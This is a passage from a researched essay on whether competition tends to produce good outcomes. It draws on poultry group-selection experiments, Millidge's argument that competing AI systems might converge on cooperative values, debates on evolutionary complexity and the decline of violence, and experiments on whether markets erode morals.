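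Muir and colleagues report that selecting the best individual hens from the same original population had the opposite effect. Survival got worse, and the resulting birds pecked out each other's feathers and killed more of their cage-mates. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, because they do well partly at the expense of the others. If a breeder fills a cage with such hens, total output can fall. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with a hen's own egg count as the measure and the cage's output as the goal.

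The cage-mates were half-sisters, so kinship may have contributed to the result. Muir and colleagues later tested the effect of kinship in Japanese quail. They kept 16 birds in each cage, selected for weight at 43 days, and used the same statistical method to rank all the birds. In some cages all the birds had the same father, and in others each had a different father. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection among relatives and by 0.13 grams among the others. Mortality was 6.6% among relatives and 8.5% among the others. An aggressive bird caged with its relatives lowers its own family's ranking by harming them.

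However, kinship is not always necessary. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments with flour beetles in which selecting whole groups changed population size, even though the groups consisted of random individuals. Selecting individuals had no effect.

The hens show that selection can make animals gentler very quickly and raise their output at the same time. But Muir kept the families apart and made sure that rejected ones left no descendants, which no one does for wild animals or human societies. Muir and colleagues calculate, however, that selection works almost as well when the group's performance gets only 20% of the weight, and they suspect that this milder condition may be common in nature.

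### Millidge's case for recognisable values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied arguments of this kind to competing machines in a December 2025 talk, "When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values?", published the next month. He was responding to Alexander's fear that AI systems which copy themselves quickly would lose every value except growth.

Millidge doubted that intense competition leaves only one kind of winner. Plankton live under severe Malthusian conditions in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. He argued that an organism cannot be good at everything because its energy is limited, and that each new species creates opportunities for others. Also, as a species becomes common, other species gain more by evolving ways to eat, infect or outmanoeuvre it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent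 selection, and Millidge compared it to weaker countries forming an alliance against a conqueror.

This explains why competition can preserve variety, but variety doesn't guarantee value. A world of many different unconscious machines would still be Bostrom's uninhabited society. Millidge accepted that plankton presumably have no values, then discussed where human values came from.

Millidge argued that strong competition produced people and everything they care about, so a theory in which it destroys all values must be wrong somewhere. Cooperation is a powerful way to compete, because a group can defeat individuals who fight alone, and many human drives help keep groups together. Affection and friendship lead people to help those who will help them later. Anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Envy helps prevent any one person from becoming too powerful.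 Play and curiosity serve instead to make animals explore and learn. He pointed out that many other mammals seem to have similar drives.

Societies then turn these drives into ideas such as justice, duty and charity, and teach them to each generation. Millidge counted liberalism among these ideas. He described it as a way for people with different beliefs to work together, and credited it with helping some societies outcompete others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He thought a society of machines might arrive at similar ideas independently.

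He also disagreed with Alexander about spare resources. He argued that when selection relaxes, traits drift at random, and most random changes produce something neither fit nor valuable. This is a fair point about genes but less convincing about people, who can choose what to do with their free time. Many have used it for music or science.

Millidge listed six conditions under which competition produces cooperation, and thought that several of them might fail or change among machines.

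| Condition | Why it matters | What may change among machines |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can unite against a bully | Gaps in power may become very large |
| Gains from trade | Both sides can benefit from dealing with each other | Machines with one fixed goal each may have less to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | Machines may read each other's minds, so cheating becomes impossible |
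| Memory and reputation | Agents can reward honesty and avoid cheats | Memories will probably be longer and better |
| Communication | Agents can negotiate and make plans together | Machines may exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computation | Agents adopt general rules, such as not stealing | Machines may calculate each time whether cheating pays |

Cooperation would be most at risk if the first condition failed. But Millidge stressed that an agent can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others combined. A machine with 30% of all resources, facing ten others with 7% each, is more than four times as powerful as any rival but still has to fear an alliance. Carlsmith uses the example of a staple-maker and a paperclip-maker to suggest that two agents with quite different goals can still gain from sharing factories.

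With perfect monitoring and unlimited calculation, machines might cooperate better than humans do, but they would no longer need the trust, loyalty and indignation that humans use to keep each other honest. Millidge thought that losing these might even be good where cheating had become impossible. He also expected that machines might merge, as single cells once joined to form animals, and that the resulting minds would combine their members' values. In that case the game theory of separate agents would no longer apply, and the whole population might end up as one mind.

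### What readers of the talk disputed

Several readers of the transcript of Millidge's talk thought he expected too much convergence. One argued that evolution could have made tool-using social animals with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another thought that how much convergence to expect depends on how precisely one describes the drive. An animal that needs partners will probably come to associate them with good things, but it need not develop grooming, tenderness or anything else people would recognise as friendship.

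*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a possible example. It suggests that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and that this is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Sympathy would then be a by-product of a shortcut that works only between similar brains. Aliens that were better at arithmetic might have tracked exactly how closely they were related to each other, and relied on explicit agreements for everything else. The site calls its account of sympathy a guess, and the aliens are imaginary. But ants cooperate in enormous colonies, mostly through kinship, so human feelings are not the only way to hold a large society together.

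A second objection was that competition produced kindness mainly between humans of similar power. One reader said the way humans have treated other species is not encouraging. Muir's hens, for example, became kinder to each other, but humans still kept them in cages for their eggs. Millidge's first condition predicts this, because hens can't form an alliance against farmers. Some people care about hens and have campaigned for laws to protect them. But their concern goes beyond what mutual advantage requires, so it gives little reason to expect the same from machines shaped by competition.

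The most basic objection was that machine cooperation may not be what people mean by human values. One reader, like Bostrom, compared such machines to corporations, which can keep agreements without mattering for their own sake. Humans might also have no place in the machines' alliances. Another reader distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from treating her well because it is useful. Someone who treats her well only for that reason will betray her when circumstances change. It makes little moral difference whether he worked out the benefit just now or has followed a convenient habit for years, since he can drop the habit once it stops being useful.

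*Response to nostalgebraist*, an essay on whether a future without humans could be good, makes the same point about companies, which cooperate through contracts, audits and deposits without caring about each other's profits. It adds that some very capable people seem to feel no compassion at all. The essay concedes that contracts cannot fully replace real concern, if only because partners who care about each other don't need lawyers every time something changes.

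This concession leaves some room for Millidge's view. Robert Frank, the economist who wrote about elk antlers, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings such as guilt and loyalty can benefit people because they are hard to fake. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer business partner than someone who is honest only when it benefits him, so others prefer to deal with him. Genuine kindness could therefore survive competition wherever others can recognise it. Machines that can inspect each other's code might earn the same trust through a binding commitment to keep agreements, without having any such feelings.

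Another contribution to the discussion defended a more modest claim than convergence, namely that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but does not do so systematically. Cooperation may be a common result wherever many agents compete, though it need not include humans or preserve the values they now consider good.

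## What the record of life and human welfare shows

Life has gone from bacteria to people, and most people today live longer and own more than their ancestors did. The conditions under which competition produces good results might therefore be common, but a record of improvement does not necessarily reflect a tendency to improve. McShea gives the example of the stock market, which could rise for ninety years by chance.

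He also warns against judging by the best case. One die averages 3.5, while the highest of ten dice averages about 5.8. Similarly, the most successful group on record will usually become more impressive as the number of groups grows, even if groups do not improve on average.

### A random walk away from a wall

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Full House* (1996), explained the rise of complex life without assuming any tendency toward complexity. He imagined a drunkard on a pavement thirty feet wide, with the wall of a bar on one side and a gutter on the other. Each stagger takes him five feet toward the wall or the gutter, with equal probability. If he is at the wall, he stays there until a stagger takes him the other way. The walk ends when he falls into the gutter. Starting from the wall, he takes 42 staggers on average to reach the gutter, and he always gets there eventually,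 although nothing draws him toward it.

Gould thought that life began beside a similar wall, because the first organisms had to be about as simple as a living thing can be. Their descendants could become more complex but hardly any simpler. So the complexity of the most complex organism alive would tend to rise over time even if each lineage were as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. Most life has stayed simple. Bacteria were the most common form of life at the beginning and, Gould argued, they still are.

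Gould's most detailed example was planktonic forams, single-celled sea creatures that diversified three times, with mass extinctions in between. The largest species became larger each time, and palaeontologists had looked for the advantages of a bigger body. He plotted the sizes of 377 species and found that the most common size hardly changed. Sizes in the data could spread only upward, because each diversification began with small species and researchers usually washed their samples through sieves that lost anything under 150 micrometres across.

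A better test is to follow lineages that start well above the minimum complexity life can have, so they can become either simpler or more complex. Gould knew of only a few such studies, and none had found a bias toward complexity. Because parasites often become simpler than their ancestors, he thought there might even be a slight bias toward simplicity.

The journalist Robert Wright thought that Gould had overlooked how organisms affect each other. Gould reasoned that climates and sea levels change at random, so species adapting to them should change at random too. Wright (1999) replied that a creature's surroundings consist largely of other creatures. The bombardier beetle, for example, mixes two substances to make a scalding spray. Skunks and one species of mouse have since evolved ways to make the beetle waste its spray before they eat it. Wright also cited measurements by Harry Jerison,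 who found that relative brain size had grown over millions of years in both the carnivores and the herbivores of North America. Comparable South American herbivores, which Wright says faced no predators, showed almost no growth. (South America did have large predatory birds and relatives of marsupials, so the comparison is less clear than he suggests.)

Later studies partly support each of them. *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015) compared 17,208 genera from the last 542 million years. Average body volume rose 150-fold, and random drift away from a small starting size could not explain the increase. But most of the increase occurred because groups that were already large-bodied diversified more, not because lineages grew steadily larger. *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that the data could not include many tiny animals.

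Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, tested complexity rather than size. They measured how much the bones within a single backbone differ from one another in 35 living mammals and 15 extinct relatives, and compared seven models of how the differences arose. Gould's random walk and a steady upward trend fitted worst. The best model had two jumps, the larger among the cynodonts, the group from which mammals evolved. Jones and colleagues suggest that greater stamina was the cause. Complexity rose here for a particular reason at a particular time, so this case gives no grounds for expecting it to rise everywhere.

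### Wright's widening circles

Wright still had to connect complexity to human good, since a more complex backbone does not make anyone's life better. He did so in his book *Nonzero* (2000), which he summarised in Metanexus' *Nonzero*. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose, as the three astronauts of Apollo 13 would either all get home or all die. Wright held that both evolution and history produce larger games of this kind. Genes that share a body mostly survive or perish together. Among people, new technology makes it worthwhile to deal with more distant strangers, and new institutions make those dealings safe. He thought this growth so probable "as to border on the inevitable".

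Wright believed that moral concern spreads as people come to depend on each other. Greek cities had enslaved and massacred each other's citizens, but they came to treat other Greeks better when they needed allies against Persia. Someone who buys a Japanese car has a reason not to want the people who made it bombed. Wright admitted that hating outsiders often makes members of a group friendlier to each other, but he thought that trade and shared dangers such as climate change could unite people without an enemy.

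This mechanism does protect people, but only to the extent that others need their goodwill. The cotton trade of the early nineteenth century connected mill owners, workers and customers on several continents, all of whom gained something from it. It also raised the demand for slaves, who were essential to the trade and had no say in its terms. Wider trade can therefore make some of the people involved worse off.

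### What any observer would find

Wright's confidence also depends on how lucky life on Earth has been. Bostrom asks us to suppose that life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent observers evolved. All observers would then live on the other 0.1% and see a long history of success behind them. They would see the same thing if nearly every planet with life produced observers, so the history of success gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

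Some philosophers reject this conclusion because they hold that, other things being equal, our existence favours theories on which there are more observers. If observers evolve on 99.9% of planets with life rather than 0.1%, there are 999 times as many planets with observers, so this rule multiplies the odds in favour of the 99.9% theory by 999. Bostrom has argued against the rule because it would also make us nearly certain that the universe is enormous before we had looked at it.

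Wright has a different answer to people who call humanity a lucky accident. He says that a lottery winner is very lucky, but it takes no luck for somebody to win. This is true of a lottery in which every draw has a winner, but Bostrom asks how many draws have none.

Bostrom thought a much more careful study of evolutionary history might get around the problem. The most useful evidence concerns events that our existence did not require. Eyes and flight have evolved many times in separate lineages, and octopuses and crows became clever independently of our ancestors. These steps therefore look fairly easy once animals exist. But the complex cell from which all plants and animals descend seems to have arisen only once, and its origin may have been extremely unlikely. Finding life on Mars with a separate origin would show that life starts easily, though we would learn nothing from it about the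 later steps.

The timing of human evolution is another clue to how likely it was. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that if evolution needs n very unlikely steps, then on the few planets where all of them happen, the last comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Humans appeared roughly four billion years after life began, and Earth may remain habitable for about one billion more, as expected if there were four such steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues replied in 2025 that the steps may have been easy but impossible until conditions were suitable, for example until there was enough oxygen.

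Bostrom's argument applies much less to recent improvements in human welfare. For thousands of years nearly half of all children died, and people were still there to observe it, so the fall in child deaths is real evidence that something changed. Humanity's survival is not the same kind of evidence, because nobody would be here to observe our extinction.

### Farming produced more people

Farming began about 12,000 years ago and eventually displaced foraging almost everywhere, even though it was often bad for the farmers. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, compared skeletons from before and after farming began in many parts of the world. In most places the farmers' bones and teeth had more signs of infection and poor nutrition. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the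 heights their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected, though the difference became smaller and less certain after the researchers adjusted for ancestry.

James Wood and colleagues warned in 1992 that such skeletons can be misleading. A disease marks people's bones only if they live with it for some time, so healthier-looking skeletons may belong to people who died quickly. Frail children who would have died in foraging groups might also have survived on farms and grown into short adults.

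Foragers did not have easy lives either. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, treats it as well known that they were remarkably healthy and had more leisure than most modern people. But Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) found that nearly half the children in recent foraging societies died before growing up, about the same proportion as in past farming societies.

Farming probably spread because settled families had more children and an acre of crops feeds more people than an acre of forest. A large group of farmers can displace a small group of foragers even if the farmers are shorter, so a way of life can spread while making the typical person less healthy.

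Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) tested whether better land and technology benefited people in the centuries that followed. Malthus's theory implies that better harvests eventually increase population rather than income per person. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using the time since farming began in each region as a measure of its technology. To check that technology raised population rather than the reverse, they also used the number of local wild species suitable for farming, which people had not chosen. Better land and earlier farming went with much denser populations, but their effects on income per person were close to zero.

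The result for population is more secure than the one for income. Angus Maddison's estimates of early incomes cover few countries and rest partly on his assumption that poor societies lived near subsistence. But English wages fit the theory well. They rose greatly after the Black Death killed at least a third of the population, and fell again as the population recovered.

### Income and health since 1800

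Over the last two centuries, by contrast, people have become much richer and now live much longer. World income per head has risen about fourteenfold since 1820, according to the Maddison Project. James Riley estimates that life expectancy at birth was about 29 years in 1800, and the United Nations put it at 73.3 in 2024. More than 40% of children died before age five in 1800, compared with 3.7% in 2023. About one person in ten still lives on less than the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day, but most people were about that poor in 1820.

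Competition helped improve human welfare. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's division into rival states helped science, because thinkers persecuted by one ruler could move to another country. Firms competed to sell cheaper cloth, soap and food. China's poverty rate fell sharply after its government let farmers and firms sell for profit.

Competition and growth did much less for health without public action. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large industrial cities fell below 30 in the 1830s, while the economy was growing. The demographer Samuel Preston calculated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed the rest to causes such as vaccines, insecticides and better sanitation, which countries could adopt without first becoming rich.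 David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) credited clean water with nearly half the fall in deaths in large American cities between 1900 and 1936, but Mark Anderson and colleagues later re-examined that finding and found a much smaller effect. The evidence is clearer for smallpox, which governments eradicated by 1980 through a joint campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported.

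Falling birth rates also helped raise income per head. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head rises about sevenfold in a century, but if population also grows by 3%, income per head stays the same. Worldwide, women had about five children each on average in the 1950s and have about 2.25 now.

Nobody can divide the improvement exactly between these causes, because their effects multiply. If better seed doubles a farmer's harvest and a new railway doubles the price he gets, his income quadruples, and there is no correct answer to how much of the increase is due to the seed.

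Verdoux objects that people who believe in progress count the problems technology has solved but forget those it has created. He lists 23 kinds of risk that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, compared with one or two before 1945. The exact number means little, since four of the 23 are "something unforeseen". But he is right that the usual figures omit such risks. Life expectancy is calculated from deaths that have occurred, so it can rise every year while a catastrophic war becomes more likely.

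### Has violence declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over thousands of years. His strongest evidence is the murder rate, which in England fell from roughly 20 or more per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century. Other parts of western Europe had similar declines. He also estimated that violence caused about 15% of deaths in societies without a state, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century, including its wars and genocides. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied that the prehistoric sites Pinker used were unusually violent. Pinker attributed the decline to several causes, including strong states, trade and the spread of reasoning, not to competition alone.

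The dispute is mostly about war. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) studied more than 500 conflicts from the last two thousand years that killed at least 3,000 people each, adjusting the death tolls for the growth of world population. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so the average toll of past wars probably understates the true average, by a factor of at least three on their estimate. They also found no sign that the gaps between wars of a given size were growing. Wars that kill ten million people have come more than a century apart on average. If such wars come at random, once a century on average, there is a 45% chance that any 80-year period will have none, so their absence since 1945 could easily be luck.

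Pinker answered that he had described a decline and never promised that it would continue. The test also does not rule out a real change. Aaron Clauset (2018) analysed 95 wars between states and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it would be statistically distinguishable from chance.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), measured separately how often states fight and how deadly their wars are. There are many more countries now than in 1815, so he divided the number of times states used force by the number of pairs of states able to fight each other. He found no decline until the end of the Cold War. He then compared battle deaths with the populations of the warring countries, and found that wars had not become less deadly over two centuries.

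Braumoeller and Pinker disagree partly because they use different denominators. Pinker divides war deaths by world population, so a war that kills a million people counts as one death per 1,000 people in a world of one billion, but only one per 8,000 in a world of eight billion. His measure is the better guide to an ordinary person's risk, while Braumoeller's is the better guide to whether states have become more peaceful. There is little reason to be confident that they have. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its data begin in 1946.

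### From "has improved" to "must improve"

Incomes, health and child survival have improved since 1800, and few claims about history have better evidence. Murder has also become much rarer in western Europe since the Middle Ages. Whether war has declined is still uncertain.

The skeletons of early farmers are usually read as showing that farming spread for thousands of years while leaving many people shorter and sicker than foragers. If that reading is right, the claim that things must improve is false, even though life expectancy has since risen to 73.

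The claim that things tend to improve is harder to judge. Child deaths have fallen since 1950 in nearly every country, under democracies and dictatorships, and in market and planned economies. That looks like more than luck, but these nearly 200 countries learned from the same science and copied each other's vaccines, so they are not independent tests. They support a tendency to improve that holds while knowledge grows, governments provide clean water and vaccines, and population grows more slowly than output. Bostrom thought that selection could eventually make population grow at least as fast as output.

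## What markets do to people's morals

Markets might make people's morals worse, which the figures for income and health wouldn't show. In terms of Price's equation, bankrupting scrupulous firms counts as selection, while making their owners less scrupulous counts as transmission. Selection can reward dubious conduct even if trading corrupts nobody. Nguyen notes that shares in Palantir, a data company, rose by more than 400% in five years despite constant controversy over its surveillance technology. A loss of scruples would be harder to repair, because the laws that restrain firms depend on people who want those laws and mostly obey them.

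### Gentle manners or borrowed morals

In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two opposite views of what commerce does to people. Most eighteenth-century writers thought it improved them. Montesquieu wrote that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle", and Thomas Paine thought trade made nations and individuals friendlier by making them useful to each other. Hirschman found the most detailed explanation in a business handbook of 1704. A merchant needs customers and credit, so he learns to be polite, prudent and honest, or at least to look honest. The German sociologist Georg Simmel later added that business rivals compete for customers, so they have to study customers' wishes almost as closely as a lover would.

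The opposing view, which Hirschman called the self-destruction thesis, is that markets use up morals they cannot replace. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that contracts depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint, which people had inherited from older, more religious societies. He thought these habits weaken as people get used to pursuing their own advantage. Joseph Schumpeter thought capitalism also taught people to question every authority, and that they would eventually question private property too. Hirschman replied that societies also repair themselves, as they did with factory laws and social security.

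He thought both theses were probably true at once. Regular trade builds trust and empathy, but it also brings calculation into every part of life, so a society's morals are "constantly depleted and replenished". He compared this to a firm that has both income and expenses. He thought social critics resisted the idea because it would stop them from impressing the public with predictions of an inevitable outcome.

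Hirschman also pointed out that in the perfectly competitive market of the welfare theorem, anonymous buyers and sellers have no reason to bargain or get to know each other, so trade would create no friendships or reputations. If commerce does make people gentler, it is because real markets fall short of this ideal.

Fourcade and Healy write in *Moral Views of Market Society* that these rival views persist in more recent scholarship. Hirschman's position is hard to refute because almost any moral change is consistent with some mixture of depletion and replenishment. To learn more, researchers have to measure which effect is larger, and where.

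### Sharing money in small societies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, publishing the main results in 2001 and 2005. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous member of the same community. If the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. University students usually offer between 40 and 50%. Average offers in the 15 societies ranged from about a quarter among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose families live largely independently, to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

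Offers were higher in societies where people traded more and depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. In the 2005 analysis, the two factors together explained roughly half of the variation in average offers. But individuals who traded more than their neighbours did not offer noticeably more. If trade makes people fairer, it probably does so through customs that a whole community shares.

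A second study, published in 2010, covered 15 populations and measured market integration by the share of food that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. For every 20-percentage-point increase in that share, offers rose by roughly two to three percentage points, depending on the game. Members of a world religion also made higher offers in some of the games.

These results count against the idea that markets generally make people meaner, but they do not show that markets made anyone fairer. Traders may prefer places where people already deal honestly, and towns with markets often have schools, courts and missionaries too. *Fair Topologies* suggests that the pattern of contacts within a society may itself shape its norms of fairness. The games may also measure something narrower than morality. Some Orma herders in Kenya contributed generously in one game, which they compared to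 *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. They may have been following the rules of that custom.

### Ten euros or a mouse

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the effect of markets on morals in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They used surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have been killed. Participants watched a video of mice dying slowly in gas. Then 124 of them chose, alone, between saving a mouse and taking €10, and 46% took the money.

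Others acted as buyers or sellers. In the simplest market, one buyer and one seller had ten rounds to agree on how to split €20, and a mouse was killed if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers in this market, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that the figure was 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. Prices in the larger market also fell over time. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

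Szech explained in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) that a market lets people share guilt and make excuses. When the goods had no moral significance, people behaved much the same in a market as alone. One common excuse is that somebody else will make the deal anyway. This could be true in the larger market, where one seller's refusal would save no mice overall if at least eight of the nine sellers were willing to trade with the seven buyers. With one buyer and one seller, however, either could save the mouse by refusing, so the excuse cannot account for the 72%.

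The falling prices are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Matthias Sutter and colleagues pointed out in 2020, prices can fall without anyone's scruples changing. Suppose the nine sellers' minimum prices are €1, €2 and so on up to €9. Deals may begin at €10, but sellers left without a buyer will undercut the others until the price is between €7 and €8, where exactly seven want to sell.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, go further and argue that the results support the opposite conclusion. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objects to the word "erode" because it implies a lasting change in people, which the experiment could not show. It adds that the experiment may have understated the effect of markets, because even the people who chose alone had to think about money, which can make people more selfish.

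### One decision or ten

The comparison was also flawed because people who chose alone decided once, while traders had ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price he or she would accept in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition.

They replaced the mouse with a leprosy patient in India. Students in Zurich could let the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs, enough for one patient's operation, or prevent the donation and take up to 20 francs. In the market version, two students bargained over how to divide the 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the donation. In the other version, one student decided alone which divisions between herself and a passive partner she would accept. Some groups did this once and others ten times. The table gives the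 share of students willing to cancel the operation for 10 francs or less.

| | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, by lowest price accepted | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, by median price | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Comparing people who decide alone in one round with people who take part in a market for ten rounds gives 41% against 75%, almost exactly Falk and Szech's result. When both groups have the same number of rounds, the difference nearly disappears.

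The students knew that taking the money was wrong by common standards. In a separate group, 61 of 62 expected most people to call it socially inappropriate. Repetition seems to have mattered because many students wavered. Of the 98 who decided alone ten times, 57 changed their price at least once. Of these 57, 89.5% would cancel the operation for 10 francs or less if judged by their least moral choice, but only 42.1% would if judged by their most moral one. Perhaps, as Bartling and colleagues suggest, one decent choice made them feel entitled to a selfish one. Part of the effect is statistical, because the lowest of ten prices will usually be lower than a single price. But the shares were also higher when judged by the median price, so statistics can't explain all of it. The students also didn't become steadily more selfish from round to round.

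With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the one-round comparison is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The retest therefore makes an effect as large as the one Falk and Szech reported very unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. A student who would have settled for 8 francs may also be offered 12, so the agreed price can overstate the least they would have accepted. Bartling and colleagues checked for this by counting everyone who accepted any sum up to 20 francs, and again found no significant difference between market and non-market choices.

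They did not claim that markets never affect morals. In an earlier experiment by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015), firms could make a product cheaply by harming a third person. Many buyers in Switzerland paid extra to avoid the harm, even when competition increased. But buyers showed less concern for others than people making a comparable choice outside a market. Swiss and Chinese participants cared about equally for others outside the market, yet the harmful product was more common in the Chinese markets. So the effect of a market seems to depend on what people in it expect of each other. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) similarly found that people used the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway only when there was no clear norm against the selfish choice.

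### Forty-five versions of the same question

A single experiment has to represent "competition" and "morality" with something participants can do in an hour or less. To find out how much the choice of design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design online experiments for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), each with one version with competition and one without. They drew 50 of the 95 designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to these experiments, about 400 to each.

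In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores. In the competitive version, they got a £0.70 bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival. In another design, 25 people competed at moving sliders for a £10 prize, and everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In a third, the fastest workers in a group of four won medals and could add to or reduce the others' money.

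On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations, about half the size researchers usually call small. A typical person who competed would have behaved better than about 47% of those who did not. Four designs produced clear evidence of harm and one of a benefit.

The effect of competition varied between designs by much more than the size of the average effect. After allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17. If they follow a normal distribution, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A researcher who tried only one design could easily have reached a confident conclusion in either direction, and this applies to the mouse experiment too.

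The average is a little uncertain. In four designs, noticeably more people dropped out of one version than the other, and excluding those designs reduces the effect to about 0.065. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly did not, on their own, provide evidence of an effect.

Huber and colleagues add that the participants were English speakers competing online against strangers, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Their experiments also tested competition in general, and many involved no buying or selling. In 26 of the 45, how morally people behaved affected their chances of winning. In the puzzle experiment, for instance, the competitive version paid liars more. Extra lying there may reflect a bigger temptation rather than weaker scruples. The distinction makes little difference to the victim of a lie, but it matters for understanding what competition does to character,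 because behaviour that depends on temptation should improve when the temptation goes.

### When a fine becomes a price

Markets also bring payment into matters that people used to treat as duties. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood would discourage people who donate out of concern for others. Economists now call this effect crowding out. The sociologist Talcott Parsons had a related worry, according to Ergen and Kohl. He thought open competition was dangerous in medicine because patients cannot judge the treatment they get and have to rely on doctors' professional ethics.

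The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied for 20 weeks in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at these centres, with no similar increase at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

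Apparently the parents had felt bad about making the teacher stay late, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. They may also have concluded from such a small fine that lateness was not very serious. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it involved only ten centres. Gneezy and Rustichini followed them for only a few weeks after the fine ended, so nobody knows whether the old courtesy eventually returned.

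The economist Samuel Bowles, who also worked on the study of small-scale societies, set out when this happens in *The Moral Economy* (2016) and earlier papers. In simplified form, his account is:

total effect of an incentive = direct effect of the money + effect through people's values

Suppose guilt deters a parent from being late as strongly as a fine of 15 shekels would, and any fine removes the guilt. A fine of 10 shekels then gives her less reason to be on time than she had before, but a fine of 30 gives her more. An incentive can therefore crowd out a moral motive and still work. When Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in 2012, they found that incentives sometimes backfired and sometimes worked, but less well than they would on entirely selfish people.

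Bowles also described cases in which money and values reinforce each other. In 2002 Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90%. The tax was about as small as the Haifa fine, but it followed a public campaign about litter, so people could see it as a reminder of a duty. The parents in Haifa had received no such explanation. Bowles's account suggests that incentives do most damage when people take them as a sign of distrust, an attempt to control them, or permission to think only about money. Incentives do less damage, and may strengthen people's values, when people understand the purpose and think it fair.

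Paying for blood can discourage donors, as Titmuss feared, but it does not always do so. In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), offering payment reduced the share of women willing to become donors but not the share of men, and the women's willingness recovered when they could give the money to charity. Later field studies, mostly of gifts and vouchers rather than cash, have usually found that rewards increase blood donations.

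### Fairness to strangers

The self-destruction thesis is about changes over several generations, which an hour-long experiment can't detect. Ideally, researchers would open markets in some villages chosen at random, leave others without them, and compare them decades later. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence on long exposure comes from places where markets happened to develop.

Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) tested 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some households live mostly by hunting and fishing while their neighbours work for wages. People who took part in the market behaved more honestly toward anonymous strangers than those who did not. People outside the market were more honest toward fellow villagers than toward strangers, while market participants made little distinction. Comparing neighbours removes differences between villages, but people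 still choose how to earn a living, and that choice may reflect their character.

Devesh Rustagi (2024) reduced this problem by comparing members of the same clan in Ethiopia who lived at different distances from a market. He reports that exposure to markets strengthened their civic values and willingness to make rules. Benjamin Enke (2023) examined the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Stories about trust, helping others and moral rules that apply to everybody were more common in groups that had money and traded with other communities. They were also more common in groups nearer to old trade routes. Enke called his evidence of causation tentative, and folklore shows what people admired, which is not always what they did.

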